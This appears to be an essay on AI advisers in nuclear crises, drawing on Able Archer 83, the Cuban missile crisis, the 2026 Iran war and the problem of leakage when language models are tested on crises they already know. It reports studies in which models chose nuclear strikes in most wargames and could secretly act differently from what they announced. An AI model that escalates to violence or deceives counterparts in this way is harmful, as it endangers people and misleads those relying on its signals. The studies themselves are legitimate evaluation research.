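The KGB understood part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that General Shapkin, a KGB deputy head of foreign intelligence, warned East German colleagues in August 1984 that a large number of signs could be deceptive. He wanted the list to include only those that were indispensable to a surprise attack. The KGB also planned to give officers abroad general tasks instead of the list itself, partly to avoid boilerplate reports. This was sensible, because officers find it harder to supply what headquarters is counting when they don't know exactly what that is.

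These plans came nine months after Able Archer, and it is unclear how much of RYAN was working during the exercise. The board describes a computer that had been in use for years, while Miles, drawing on East German and other Soviet-bloc archives, describes a research project. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB set up a dedicated division only in July 1984 and settled the final list of 292 signs in 1986.

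The two accounts may partly describe different things, since a model of the balance of power could have been running while the system for weighing warning signs was still under development. Outsiders can't check this because censors have blacked out many of the board's sources and the KGB's archives are mostly closed.

### Able Archer and General Perroots

Able Archer 83 was the last part of a larger series of NATO exercises. In its fictional scenario, which Miles summarises, Soviet troops used chemical weapons as they crossed into West Germany on 4 November. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out nuclear attack.

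The procedures were more realistic than before. According to the Advisory Board, the imaginary forces had started at general alert in earlier years, but in 1983 they were moved there from normal readiness through a series of messages. Some American aircraft also left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet officer listening in could have heard what sounded like NATO preparing for war in stages. But the White House had kept several senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

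Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert by the evening of 2 November, but sources disagree on whether the exercise had started by then. The title of a US intelligence report from that December gives the exercise's dates as 2–11 November, while the board and Miles give 7–11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) also rejects the earlier start date, citing a US Air Force report written soon after the exercise. If the later dates are correct, the alert began five days before the exercise and looks more like a planned precaution than sudden panic.

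Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, read about the alert on the morning of 5 November. In his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), he recalls that one squadron in each regiment had orders to arm its aircraft and have them ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, that meant at least 108 aircraft. Another intercept showed that a squadron at Neuruppin had asked to fly without its jamming pods because they caused an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

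Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots advised watching the situation carefully, because there was too little evidence to justify a real alert.

Perroots did not know at the time that Soviet air units in Poland had gone on alert too, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He learned this from a report that reached him in December. He also did not know that most Soviet aircraft facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying. Nobody noticed for about a week, partly because a weekend and then the 7 November holiday seemed to explain it. In 1985 Gordievsky added that Moscow's analysts had expected the West to attack from the alert stage known as State Orange, which NATO was simulating when Perroots gave his advice. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he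 had known all this.

His uncertainty is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will help in a crisis by combining intelligence faster. If an AI adviser had found the Polish alert on 5 November, it would have had a stronger case for raising American readiness, as O'Hanlon predicts a machine would have done. Gordievsky's information was a reason not to raise it, because it suggested that an American alert would look to Moscow like the attack it expected. An adviser that knew of the Polish alert but not Gordievsky's information might well have given worse advice than Perroots, who knew of neither.

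The board proposed a method for such cases called comparative risk assessment. Analysts would state each serious explanation, then estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. The board listed three explanations for Soviet behaviour in these years: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear of an American attack. It gave no numbers, but some invented ones show how the method works.

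| Explanation | Chance that it is true | Harm if analysts wrongly reject it | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Power struggle | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Real fear of attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

Here the least likely explanation deserves the most attention. American intelligence analysts did the opposite in their estimate of May 1984. They settled on propaganda as the explanation and wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. They argued that a frightened Soviet Union would have put all its forces on alert, but did not mention that nobody had seen it do so since the Second World War. They also tended to assume that units they had no information about had stayed at normal readiness.

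### Did Soviet leaders fear an attack?

After more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, the Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. Its best argument is that the Soviets hid much of what they did. A government that was only pretending to be afraid would want others to see its preparations, but Soviet commanders secretly grounded aircraft and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Such measures were also costly, and William Casey, the head of the CIA, made a similar point to President Ronald Reagan in June 1984, when he distinguished political bluster from costly military preparations.

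Documents released later strengthened this side of the case. In *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, Jones and Hoffman (2021) read Perroots's account and related records as confirming that aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs stood on 24-hour alert in East Germany. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), the CIA admitted in its response to Perroots that there could have been "serious escalatory consequences".

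Miles makes the main case that there was no war scare. Soviet-bloc intelligence had watched similar exercises calmly in 1980 and 1981. He found no Soviet-bloc document in which leaders considered that Able Archer might hide an attack, or thought about striking first. Senior Russians' memoirs don't mention the exercise, though several describe the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment of those years. Andropov's statements can be cited for either side. In 1981 he told KGB officers that an American first strike was possible, but less than two months later, in July, he told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

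Miles also argues that most accounts of a near-disaster originate with Gordievsky. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the KGB panicked. It does not apply to the air force alert, which Gordievsky did not know about and American intelligence learned of from intercepted messages. Miles disputes part of this evidence too, objecting in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) that an aircraft with a jamming pod is not necessarily carrying a nuclear bomb.

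There is good evidence that Soviet commanders took unusual precautions, but much less that the Politburo expected an attack. The chief of the Soviet air forces ordered the alert in Poland, but he could have thought it prudent without believing that war was coming. The lack of alarmed documents is only moderate evidence against a scare among the leaders, because the papers most likely to show alarm are in Moscow and Miles could not see them all. Official papers also may not show what their authors thought. Markus Wolf's note of 1984 records his service's full agreement with the KGB's proposals for RYAN, but in his memoirs he called the programme a "burdensome waste of time".

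### Marking an adviser when historians disagree

We know Petrov's alarm was false because no missiles arrived. Assessments of Able Archer conflict, so an adviser's score would depend on which one is used. An adviser that reported real fear in Moscow would be wrong according to the American estimate of 1984, right according to the Advisory Board in 1990 and wrong according to Miles in 2020.

The difficulty remains when forecasts are given as probabilities. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

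| Adviser's probability that Soviet leaders feared an attack | Score if they did | Score if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Examiners will mostly reward the adviser that shares their view of the history. Those who think it more than 45 per cent likely that the leaders were afraid will expect the first adviser to score better, and those who think it less likely will prefer the second.

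A fairer test would use questions that the records can answer. On 5 November, an adviser could have estimated the chance that Soviet units in Poland were also on alert, or that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. Both turned out to be true, regardless of what the Politburo was thinking.

The adviser's recommendation can also be easier to judge than its beliefs. An American alert might have confirmed Soviet leaders' fear of an attack if they had one, and would have been unnecessary if they didn't. It would have helped only if the Soviet Union was about to strike, and neither the board nor Miles claims it had decided to. Perroots's advice against an alert was therefore sound on both accounts. So was his later suggestion that NATO move the exercise away from the 7 November holiday, so that grounded Soviet aircraft would be easier to notice.

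## Language models as crisis advisers

General Perroots's decision in November 1983 would make a good test for a language model. Researchers could give the model the reports he had read by 5 November, leave out the alert in Poland, and ask whether American forces should raise their readiness. Nobody seems to have published such a test for 1983 or 1973. Two studies from 2025 replayed October 1962 with language models, but neither describes any attempt to keep the models from using what they had learned about the crisis in training.

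### Two replays of October 1962

In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) turned the Cuban missile crisis into a game of at most four moves, with language models playing the American and Soviet leaders. On its turn, each model proposed one to three actions, each of which opened a new branch. A separate model, acting as a neutral judge, scored every possible ending for each side. A program then worked backwards from the endings to find the path that two rational players would follow if each always chose the branch that was best for his own side.

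Of 60 runs of the game with the same prompt, 56 counted as de-escalation. A four-step outline of the real crisis, based on Zagare's account, served as a comparison: the quarantine, public Soviet defiance with a private willingness to negotiate, an exchange of assurances, and the withdrawal of the missiles. The first move was of the same general type as the historical one in 32 runs, the second in 24 and the third in 26. All 43 runs that reached a fourth move ended, like the real crisis, with a step towards peace.

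The models reached the historical ending far more reliably than they followed the historical route to it. Recall of the outcome could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to treat a settlement as the sensible end of almost any route. The judge's scores make the result even harder to interpret, because the program used them to choose the path. If the judge had information about how the 1962 crisis ended, its scores could have steered the game towards peace even if the two players had none.

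*From Script to Stage* named the crisis in its instructions. A supervising model watched for departures from the expected storyline and inserted "correction events" to bring the simulation back. GPT-5 mini compared the agents' actions with history and gave them a similarity score of 72.5, while a standard text-comparison program gave them 53.5. When the researchers made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, fighting broke out on 23 and 24 October and the crisis ended in limited conflict, yet the scores fell only to 66.3 and 50.9. These scores are a poor guide to the quality of advice because they barely distinguish a peaceful settlement from armed conflict.

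The list of historical actions used for marking is also flawed. For 27 October, it lists Kennedy as ignoring the second Soviet letter and answering only the first. An agent that secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey that evening, as Kennedy did, would have lost marks.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, an earlier project that used language-model agents to simulate the two world wars. Language models' training data covers those wars even more heavily than the Cuban crisis.

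### How leakage works

Suppose researchers give a model the facts of 27 October 1962 and ask whether Kennedy should bomb the anti-aircraft site that shot down the U-2. The model was trained on memoirs, transcripts and histories of the crisis, so it can easily recognise the case from a spy plane, a blockade and missiles in Cuba. It has also learned that Kennedy held back, that peace followed and that most historians approve of his decision. It recommends restraint and gives reasons that were available at the time, such as the possibility that Moscow had not ordered the shot. This advice could pass a check for anachronisms even if the model based its recommendation on how the crisis ended.

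Some leaks involve more specific facts. A model may warn that the Luna rockets in Cuba have nuclear warheads because its training data covers Gribkov's 1992 disclosure, and it will then look wiser than the Joint Chiefs. Leakage can also make advice worse. A model trained on books written before the Turkey deal became public may overrate firmness.

A high success rate can't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. One model might recognise Cuba in nine runs out of ten and repeat the peaceful ending, and otherwise guess, choosing peace half the time. It would recommend peace in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 per cent, of runs. Another model might recognise nothing but judge well, and also recommend peace in 95 per cent of runs. Jansen and Pehlke's result of 93 per cent is equally likely under either model (a likelihood ratio of 1). To tell them apart, researchers would need a version of the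 crisis that neither model can recognise, where the first model's rate would drop to 50 per cent and the second's would stay at 95.

Telling a model to forget how a crisis ended is not enough. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research in which models told to "pretend not to know" an outcome did not reliably act as if they didn't know it.

### Asking Claude about Iran

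Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, used an instruction of this kind after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Anthropic's Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president. He told Claude to cover the possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack that would start by killing Iran's supreme leader, as well as the risks of Iranian retaliation, and to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier.

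De Waal doesn't date the prompt, but he writes about the attack as something that had already happened. Li and colleagues date the first Israeli and American strikes to 28 February, so de Waal must have asked the question after the war began.

Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It put the chance of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 per cent, of a stalemate that strengthened Iran's hardliners at 35 to 45 per cent, and of a rapid political collapse at 10 to 15 per cent. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American and Gulf facilities. That prediction was broadly in the right direction. Li and colleagues' timeline lists Iranian strikes on 28 February and attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker the next day.

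De Waal checked that all of Claude's sources dated from 26 February or earlier, which rules out one kind of leak. But Claude could still have picked out the old sources that turned out to be right if it had access to information about later events. Whether it had that access depends on when its training ended and whether it could search the web, and de Waal does not identify the version he used.

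The question itself gave the model information too. Iran had a new supreme leader by 3 March, so the prompt probably described the attack much as it had happened. Someone asking on 26 February might have described a more limited strike. The prompt also mentioned risks twice and never mentioned benefits, which would have encouraged a gloomy memo even from a model that knew nothing about the war.

A single memo is weak evidence, because models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* to eight models, five times each. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation.

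Li and colleagues studied the same war more carefully, using models whose training had ended before it began. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only the news available by then. They asked 42 questions in total that later events could help to answer. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and supplies than about political signals between several governments. Their early predictions were that the fighting would be contained quickly, but later ones moved towards a longer war.

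This design removes the models' hindsight, but Li and colleagues still had hindsight when they chose the 11 moments, partly by asking five people in the region which ones they remembered most vividly. Questioning a model only at turning points also doesn't test whether it can recognize an ordinary day. And the method lacks the opened archives that make 1962 so useful, since the secret records of a war in 2026 may stay closed for decades.

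### Disguising the crisis, or the model's century

An easier remedy is to change the names. Jensen and colleagues had two specialists in international relations write 151 scenarios, drawing partly on scholarship about real crises and disputes. The specialists removed details until a scenario no longer described any particular case. This makes the case harder to recognise, but the removed details are often evidence an adviser needs. A fully disguised version of 16 October would leave out Cuba, Berlin and the American missiles in Turkey, and an adviser could not work out Khrushchev's motives without them.

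Lightly disguising a past crisis keeps more of the evidence, but the model may still recognize it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, one invented leader is a young, Harvard-educated president with early failures in foreign policy. His rival is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins with "pragmatic peasant wisdom". Most people who know the history would think of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who designed the exercise, argues that these historical cues cannot have dictated the models' choices, because the models received identical profiles and behaved very differently. That is a fair answer to the claim that the models were only acting out the Cold War, but the cues could still have influenced all of them to some degree.

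Researchers can also alter a fact about the crisis that should change the advice. For example, in one version of 16 October the missiles cannot fire for two weeks, and in another they can fire within hours. An adviser that followed McNamara's reasoning would keep the air strike as an option only in the first version, while a model that merely remembered the quarantine would recommend it in both. But once a fact changes, the historical record no longer shows what would have happened next. A model may also notice the change and treat it as a mistake.

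Jensen and colleagues similarly put different countries in the same situation. Although only the country's name changed, seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may sometimes be sound strategy, and that their test can't show when they are. In a replay, replacing "the Soviet Union" with "State B" could therefore remove some leakage but also change the advice for other reasons.

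The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text written before the crisis. Much of this work comes from finance, where researchers want to test forecasts of share prices using models that haven't already seen the prices. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and tests confirmed that each model's knowledge ended at its cutoff year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents date-limited models that can hold a conversation, as an adviser would have to. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back much further and also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

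None of these models has training data that ends in the autumn of 1962. Data that ends in 1946 contains nothing about Castro's revolution or a Soviet nuclear weapon, while data that ends in 2013 could include most of what historians know about the crisis. The models are also small. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, compared with 235 billion for one of the models that Jensen and colleagues tested. If a small model trained only on text from before the crisis gave Kennedy bad advice, we couldn't tell whether the cause was its size or the thin evidence available in October 1962. Good advice would be more informative, because the model could not be recalling what happened. Similarly, He and colleagues treat their own results as a lower limit on how accurate forecasts can be without leakage.

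Old documents can carry modern text into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from modern scanning. That phrase does little harm, but a modern editor's introduction to a document from 1962 could reveal how the crisis ended.

Researchers can at least check whether a model recognises a case. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) sets out a method for share prices, which gives the model a company and a date, withholds all the news, and asks what it recalls. The model should give a definite answer only if it has memorised the outcome. This check is hardly worth running on October 1962 under its real name, since any large model will have memorised what happened. It is more useful for a disguised version of the crisis, provided that researchers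 ask for advice before asking which historical case the scenario resembles. A correct answer would show that the disguise had failed, but a wrong one would be less conclusive, because a model may follow a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

### What Payne's 95 per cent counts

An invented crisis has no known ending for a model to recall, but it also has no archive to check the advice against. In the best-known example, Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games lasting 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and their choice did not have to match what they had announced.

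Payne gives the figure of 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21, for two different counts. The first is games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The second is games with "tactical nuclear use". The two are easy to confuse. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first, while Payne's quotation in the same release uses the second. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes the second as "almost all games".

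The second count is also broader than its name suggests. It includes the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or something that Payne ranked higher. Two of the higher levels are only threats to destroy cities, so a model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used a tactical nuclear weapon.

The figures for individual models are lower than those for games, because a game counts if either side crosses the threshold. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

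| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the game sometimes imitated accidents by replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. This happened to GPT-5.2 twice at a very high level. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Khrushchev was in a similar position after his officers shot down the U-2.

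The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the instructions told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Models given these instructions used nuclear weapons, which is not very surprising. More strikingly, none of them ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even a symbolic concession. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions, but a player who did so in Payne's game would usually have fallen behind.

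Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. In games without a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17 per cent of the time and lost to both other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Researchers replaying 1962 should therefore run the same papers with and without ExComm's two-week deadline to see whether the deadline affects the advice.

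### Why the named crisis ends in peace

Jansen and Pehlke's models nearly always made peace in the 1962 crisis, while Payne's nearly always used nuclear weapons in a crisis based on the same period. The difference could come from memorization, since the outcome of the real crisis is well known. It could also come from the rules, because Payne's game rewarded escalation and Jansen and Pehlke's stopped after four moves. Running Payne's game with the real names, and Jansen and Pehlke's without them, could show which explanation is right.

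Others blame the training text. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University said of her team's wargames, as The Decoder reports. LeMay headed the US Air Force in October 1962 and wanted to bomb Cuba. Schneider's team suspects that the training text contains too little about peaceful settlements. The Decoder gives the Cuban crisis as an example, but it is an odd one because few events have had more written about them.

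*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a better version of this argument. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text therefore learns the threats without the doubts. The ExComm tapes are a rare public record of such doubts, and a model that recognises the 1962 crisis can draw on them. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence of how models behave, but provide little evidence of how people would.

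Payne's study has no human players for comparison, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. In an earlier experiment led by Stanford researchers, 107 national security experts worked in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the responses of similar teams. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. The scenario had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old.

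Payne's models are out of date too. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2 and Google to Gemini 4. His percentages describe three models under one set of rules, and their successors could be more or less cautious.

### Playing a leader and advising one

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He expects models to advise the people who make the decisions, as some already do, but his experiment tested models as leaders.

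A model playing a leader must act in character. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as having a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, so a reckless move could fit the role. The model must also choose one action, which the game then carries out. An adviser can present several options, explain what would change its recommendation, or suggest waiting for another reconnaissance photograph, and the person receiving the advice can reject it. On 27 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion of Cuba, which Kennedy did not order. If they had been playing the leader in a game, the same choice would have been recorded as a war.

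Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to advice by asking models to recommend one of five courses of action. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Most of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

That looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, but part of the gap arises because his figure is for whole games rather than single decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of those 32 decisions independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46 per cent. An error rate that seems low for one answer may therefore be far too high for an adviser consulted repeatedly over a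 thirteen-day crisis.

The same model can also look cautious in one study and reckless in another. GPT-5.2, one of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, launched nuclear weapons in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in another study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whatever the scenario or language. Other models' decisions varied with the language. In the most desperate scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs in English and 43 per cent in Japanese. A model playing one of Khrushchev's advisers might therefore give different advice in Russian than in English, so a replay should try both.

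Counting nuclear recommendations also leaves out much of an adviser's work. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests military planning briefs. A brief gains marks for including key facts from the papers supplied and loses them for certain errors, such as treating a moderately confident judgement about who was behind an attack as a confirmed fact. A brief of 26 October 1962 stating that the Luna rockets in Cuba carried conventional warheads would deserve the same penalty. A brief by Claude Opus 5 lost marks for listing information the commander needed without connecting it to the decision that depended on it. The equivalent on 16 October would be to ask whether the missiles were operational without adding that the answer could rule out an air strike.

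Even a very good brief may not improve the decision. Panda and Reddie want models to assist human players, for example by helping them think through an opponent's likely replies. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials the same crisis papers, letting one group consult a model, and comparing what the groups recommend. A disguised or invented crisis would work better than the real papers of 1962, because neither the officials nor the model would have the ending in advance. The researchers could also include a hidden fact, like the warheads in Cuba, to see which group asked about it.

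## What a replay can and cannot show

Researchers could repeat an experiment like that with as many groups of officials as they could recruit, but a replay of a real crisis has only one crisis and usually no comparison group, so what it can show depends a lot on its design. The replays so far differ in what the adviser knew, where its values came from, whether anybody ran the replay, and how the designers graded the advice.

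| Replay | What the adviser had | Who set its values | Run or imagined | Standard for marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1967 | Evidence from 1962, rated by analysts who knew the outcome | Nobody, since it gave only odds | Run | The estimate of September 1962 |
| JFK/CBA, 1982 | Typed reports of Soviet actions and advice | Its designers, imitating Kennedy | Run | Kennedy's early choices |
| Berkoff, 1997 | Whatever Berkoff thought an AI would have found | Berkoff | Imagined | Berkoff's own judgement |
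| *From Script to Stage*, 2025 | The crisis by name, a script and the models' memory | The script and the models' training | Run | Similarity to history |
| Jansen and Pehlke, 2025 | Roles in the crisis and the models' memory | A model that scored the endings | Run 60 times | A four-step outline of history |
| De Waal, 2026 | Public sources from before the Iran war | The prompt and Claude's training | Run once | The war that followed |

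The CIA's replay is the best of these tests because it produced figures that outsiders could dispute and compared them with something other than the president's choice. Its task was also the easiest, since it didn't involve recommending anything.

Three of the others gave credit for matching what happened in 1962, so an adviser would lose marks for improving on Kennedy's decisions. If one in ten of Kennedy's decisions was a mistake, a perfect adviser would score 90 per cent and an exact copy of Kennedy would score 100.

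A match can also easily come from adjusting the instructions or from chance. The first instruction in *From Script to Stage* was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", and the researchers kept changing their instructions in response to the results. Jansen and Pehlke had GPT-5 label each move in the game and in the historical outline. The outline uses three labels: escalation, signalling and de-escalation. If those were the only ones available, a player who picked at random would match a given historical move in about 20 of 60 runs, and the models matched the second move in 24.

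### Judging a crisis after learning how it ended

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, described the main experiments on hindsight bias for his colleagues in a 1978 article that the CIA (1999) later republished. In one experiment, 119 people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Three to six months later, the experimenters asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 84 per cent of the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

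Another experiment was closer to a replay. Volunteers read a 150-word account of the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in India in 1814, which could have ended in four ways. One group of 20 learned nothing about the ending. The other four groups were each told that a different ending was the true one. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been.

People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3 and 38.4 per cent. Across six such experiments, with 547 people, reading that an ending had happened roughly doubled the probability people gave it. At least three of the four endings in each experiment were false, so the estimates could not have risen simply because the extra sentence helped the volunteers understand the war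 better.

Hindsight bias hardly shrank when the experimenters asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and one group that had learned about the bias still could not correct for it. The volunteers were students, but Heuer thought professionals would be at least as prone to it. His small test on CIA analysts gave similar results, though he admitted they were not clear-cut. He had trouble finding analysts to test because they so rarely put numbers on their forecasts.

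If hindsight also doubled the CIA's figures for 1962, the 25 per cent chance of missiles in mid-September should have been about 12.5 per cent, and the 50 per cent chance in early October about 25 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since experienced analysts rating evidence piece by piece may behave differently from students reading a paragraph. The correction would strengthen Zlotnick's finding that an analyst could reasonably have doubted the missiles in September, but greatly weaken the suggestion that the odds had reached 50 per cent before the U-2 flight.

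Hindsight also affected which facts the volunteers thought were relevant, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing documents for a replay. An analyst who knows that the missiles came will probably include the remark about Cuba becoming "the buckle in this belt", and may leave out a dozen equally odd remarks that turned out not to matter. Even an AI model trained only on earlier text would be reading documents chosen by someone who knew the outcome.

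Hindsight can also make a good adviser seem less useful. In a study of about 320 people, one group saw 25 unfamiliar factual questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without the marks. The group gave the right answer a higher probability than it plausibly would have unaided on 19 of the questions, and on 20 when the experimenters repeated the study. An official who reads an accurate warning may likewise feel he already knew it and conclude that the adviser added nothing.

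Heuer thought it might help to ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable. If the Egyptian army had gone back to barracks on 7 October 1973, reviewers could easily have explained why, because analysts had already given the reasons before the war. If the same evidence can support confident explanations of both outcomes, it was less decisive than either explanation suggests.

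### Six tests for a "what if"

Advice matters only if following it would have changed something, so a verdict on an adviser usually includes a counterfactual. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six tests for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, goes through them in turn:

1. Clarity. State exactly what is different and what is supposed to follow from it.
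2. Logical consistency, or "cotenability". The assumptions that lead from the change to the result must be compatible with each other and with the change.
3. Historical consistency. Alter as few established facts as possible, a principle also known as the minimal-rewrite rule.
4. Theoretical consistency. The assumptions should agree with well-established theories.
5. Statistical consistency. They should agree with well-established statistical patterns.
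6. Projectability. They should have other consequences that researchers can check in the real world.

The fourth and fifth are hard to apply to nuclear crises because the study of international relations has few well-established laws, as Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. That means relying heavily on the second and third.

The claim that an AI would have avoided the Cuban missile crisis fits the minimal-rewrite rule poorly, because no computer in 1962 could have run such an adviser. A world with computers that could would have had a different history of electronics, and probably different missiles, satellites and codes. Virmajoki gives Napoleon with missiles as an example of what the rule excludes, and Kennedy with a modern AI fits the rule only slightly better.

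Virmajoki does not think the rule should always apply. We can ask what someone would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen, without explaining who took it. Similarly, we can put an AI in the Cabinet Room and leave the rest of 1962 unchanged. Levy calls this kind of change a "miracle" counterfactual. He accepts such changes for working out what a theory implies, but for explaining a particular event he wants changes that could easily have happened. Berkoff's study is useful in the first way, as an account of what he thinks good advice consists of, but it can't establish what would have happened in 1962.

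A more modest version passes the rule easily. Suppose that on 26 October somebody had asked the Joint Chiefs what the Luna rockets would do to an invasion force if armed with nuclear warheads. That changes only one question on one day, and McCone did raise the subject with Kennedy that day. Taylor considered the question a week later and still endorsed the invasion plans, so asking it in time might not have changed the Joint Chiefs' advice.

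The test of cotenability is easier to see in a famous case from economic history. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed cars sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railways, so Fogel's assumption about cars undermined his premise of an America without railways.

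The claim about the AI has a similar weakness. In Berkoff's account, Kennedy needs the AI because he clings to his first reaction and distrusts what his officials tell him. But the AI can help only if he gives up that reaction when an unfamiliar source contradicts it, and the stubbornness that makes him need the advice also makes him less likely to take it. A defender of the claim would have to explain why Kennedy would have trusted a computer more than the Joint Chiefs.

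Changing one thing can also remove the crisis itself. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election. A President Nixon willing to bomb the missile sites, as many people would expect him to have been, might also have sent American troops to rescue the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. If Castro had fallen then, there would have been no missile sites to bomb. An AI good enough to guide Kennedy through October 1962 would presumably have been advising him in 1961 as well. It might have affected the crisis through its advice about the Bay of Pigs, which a replay of the thirteen days would not include.

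### The crisis that happens anyway

People who make claims about AI and past crises usually compare a world with a crisis and no AI to a world with an AI and no crisis. The political scientist Frank Harvey insists on also considering a world in which the supposed cause changes but the outcome stays the same. The introduction to a discussion of his work, *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017), uses his study of the Iraq war as an example. Harvey concluded that Al Gore would probably also have gone to war with Iraq if he had become president in 2001, although many people assume he would not have.

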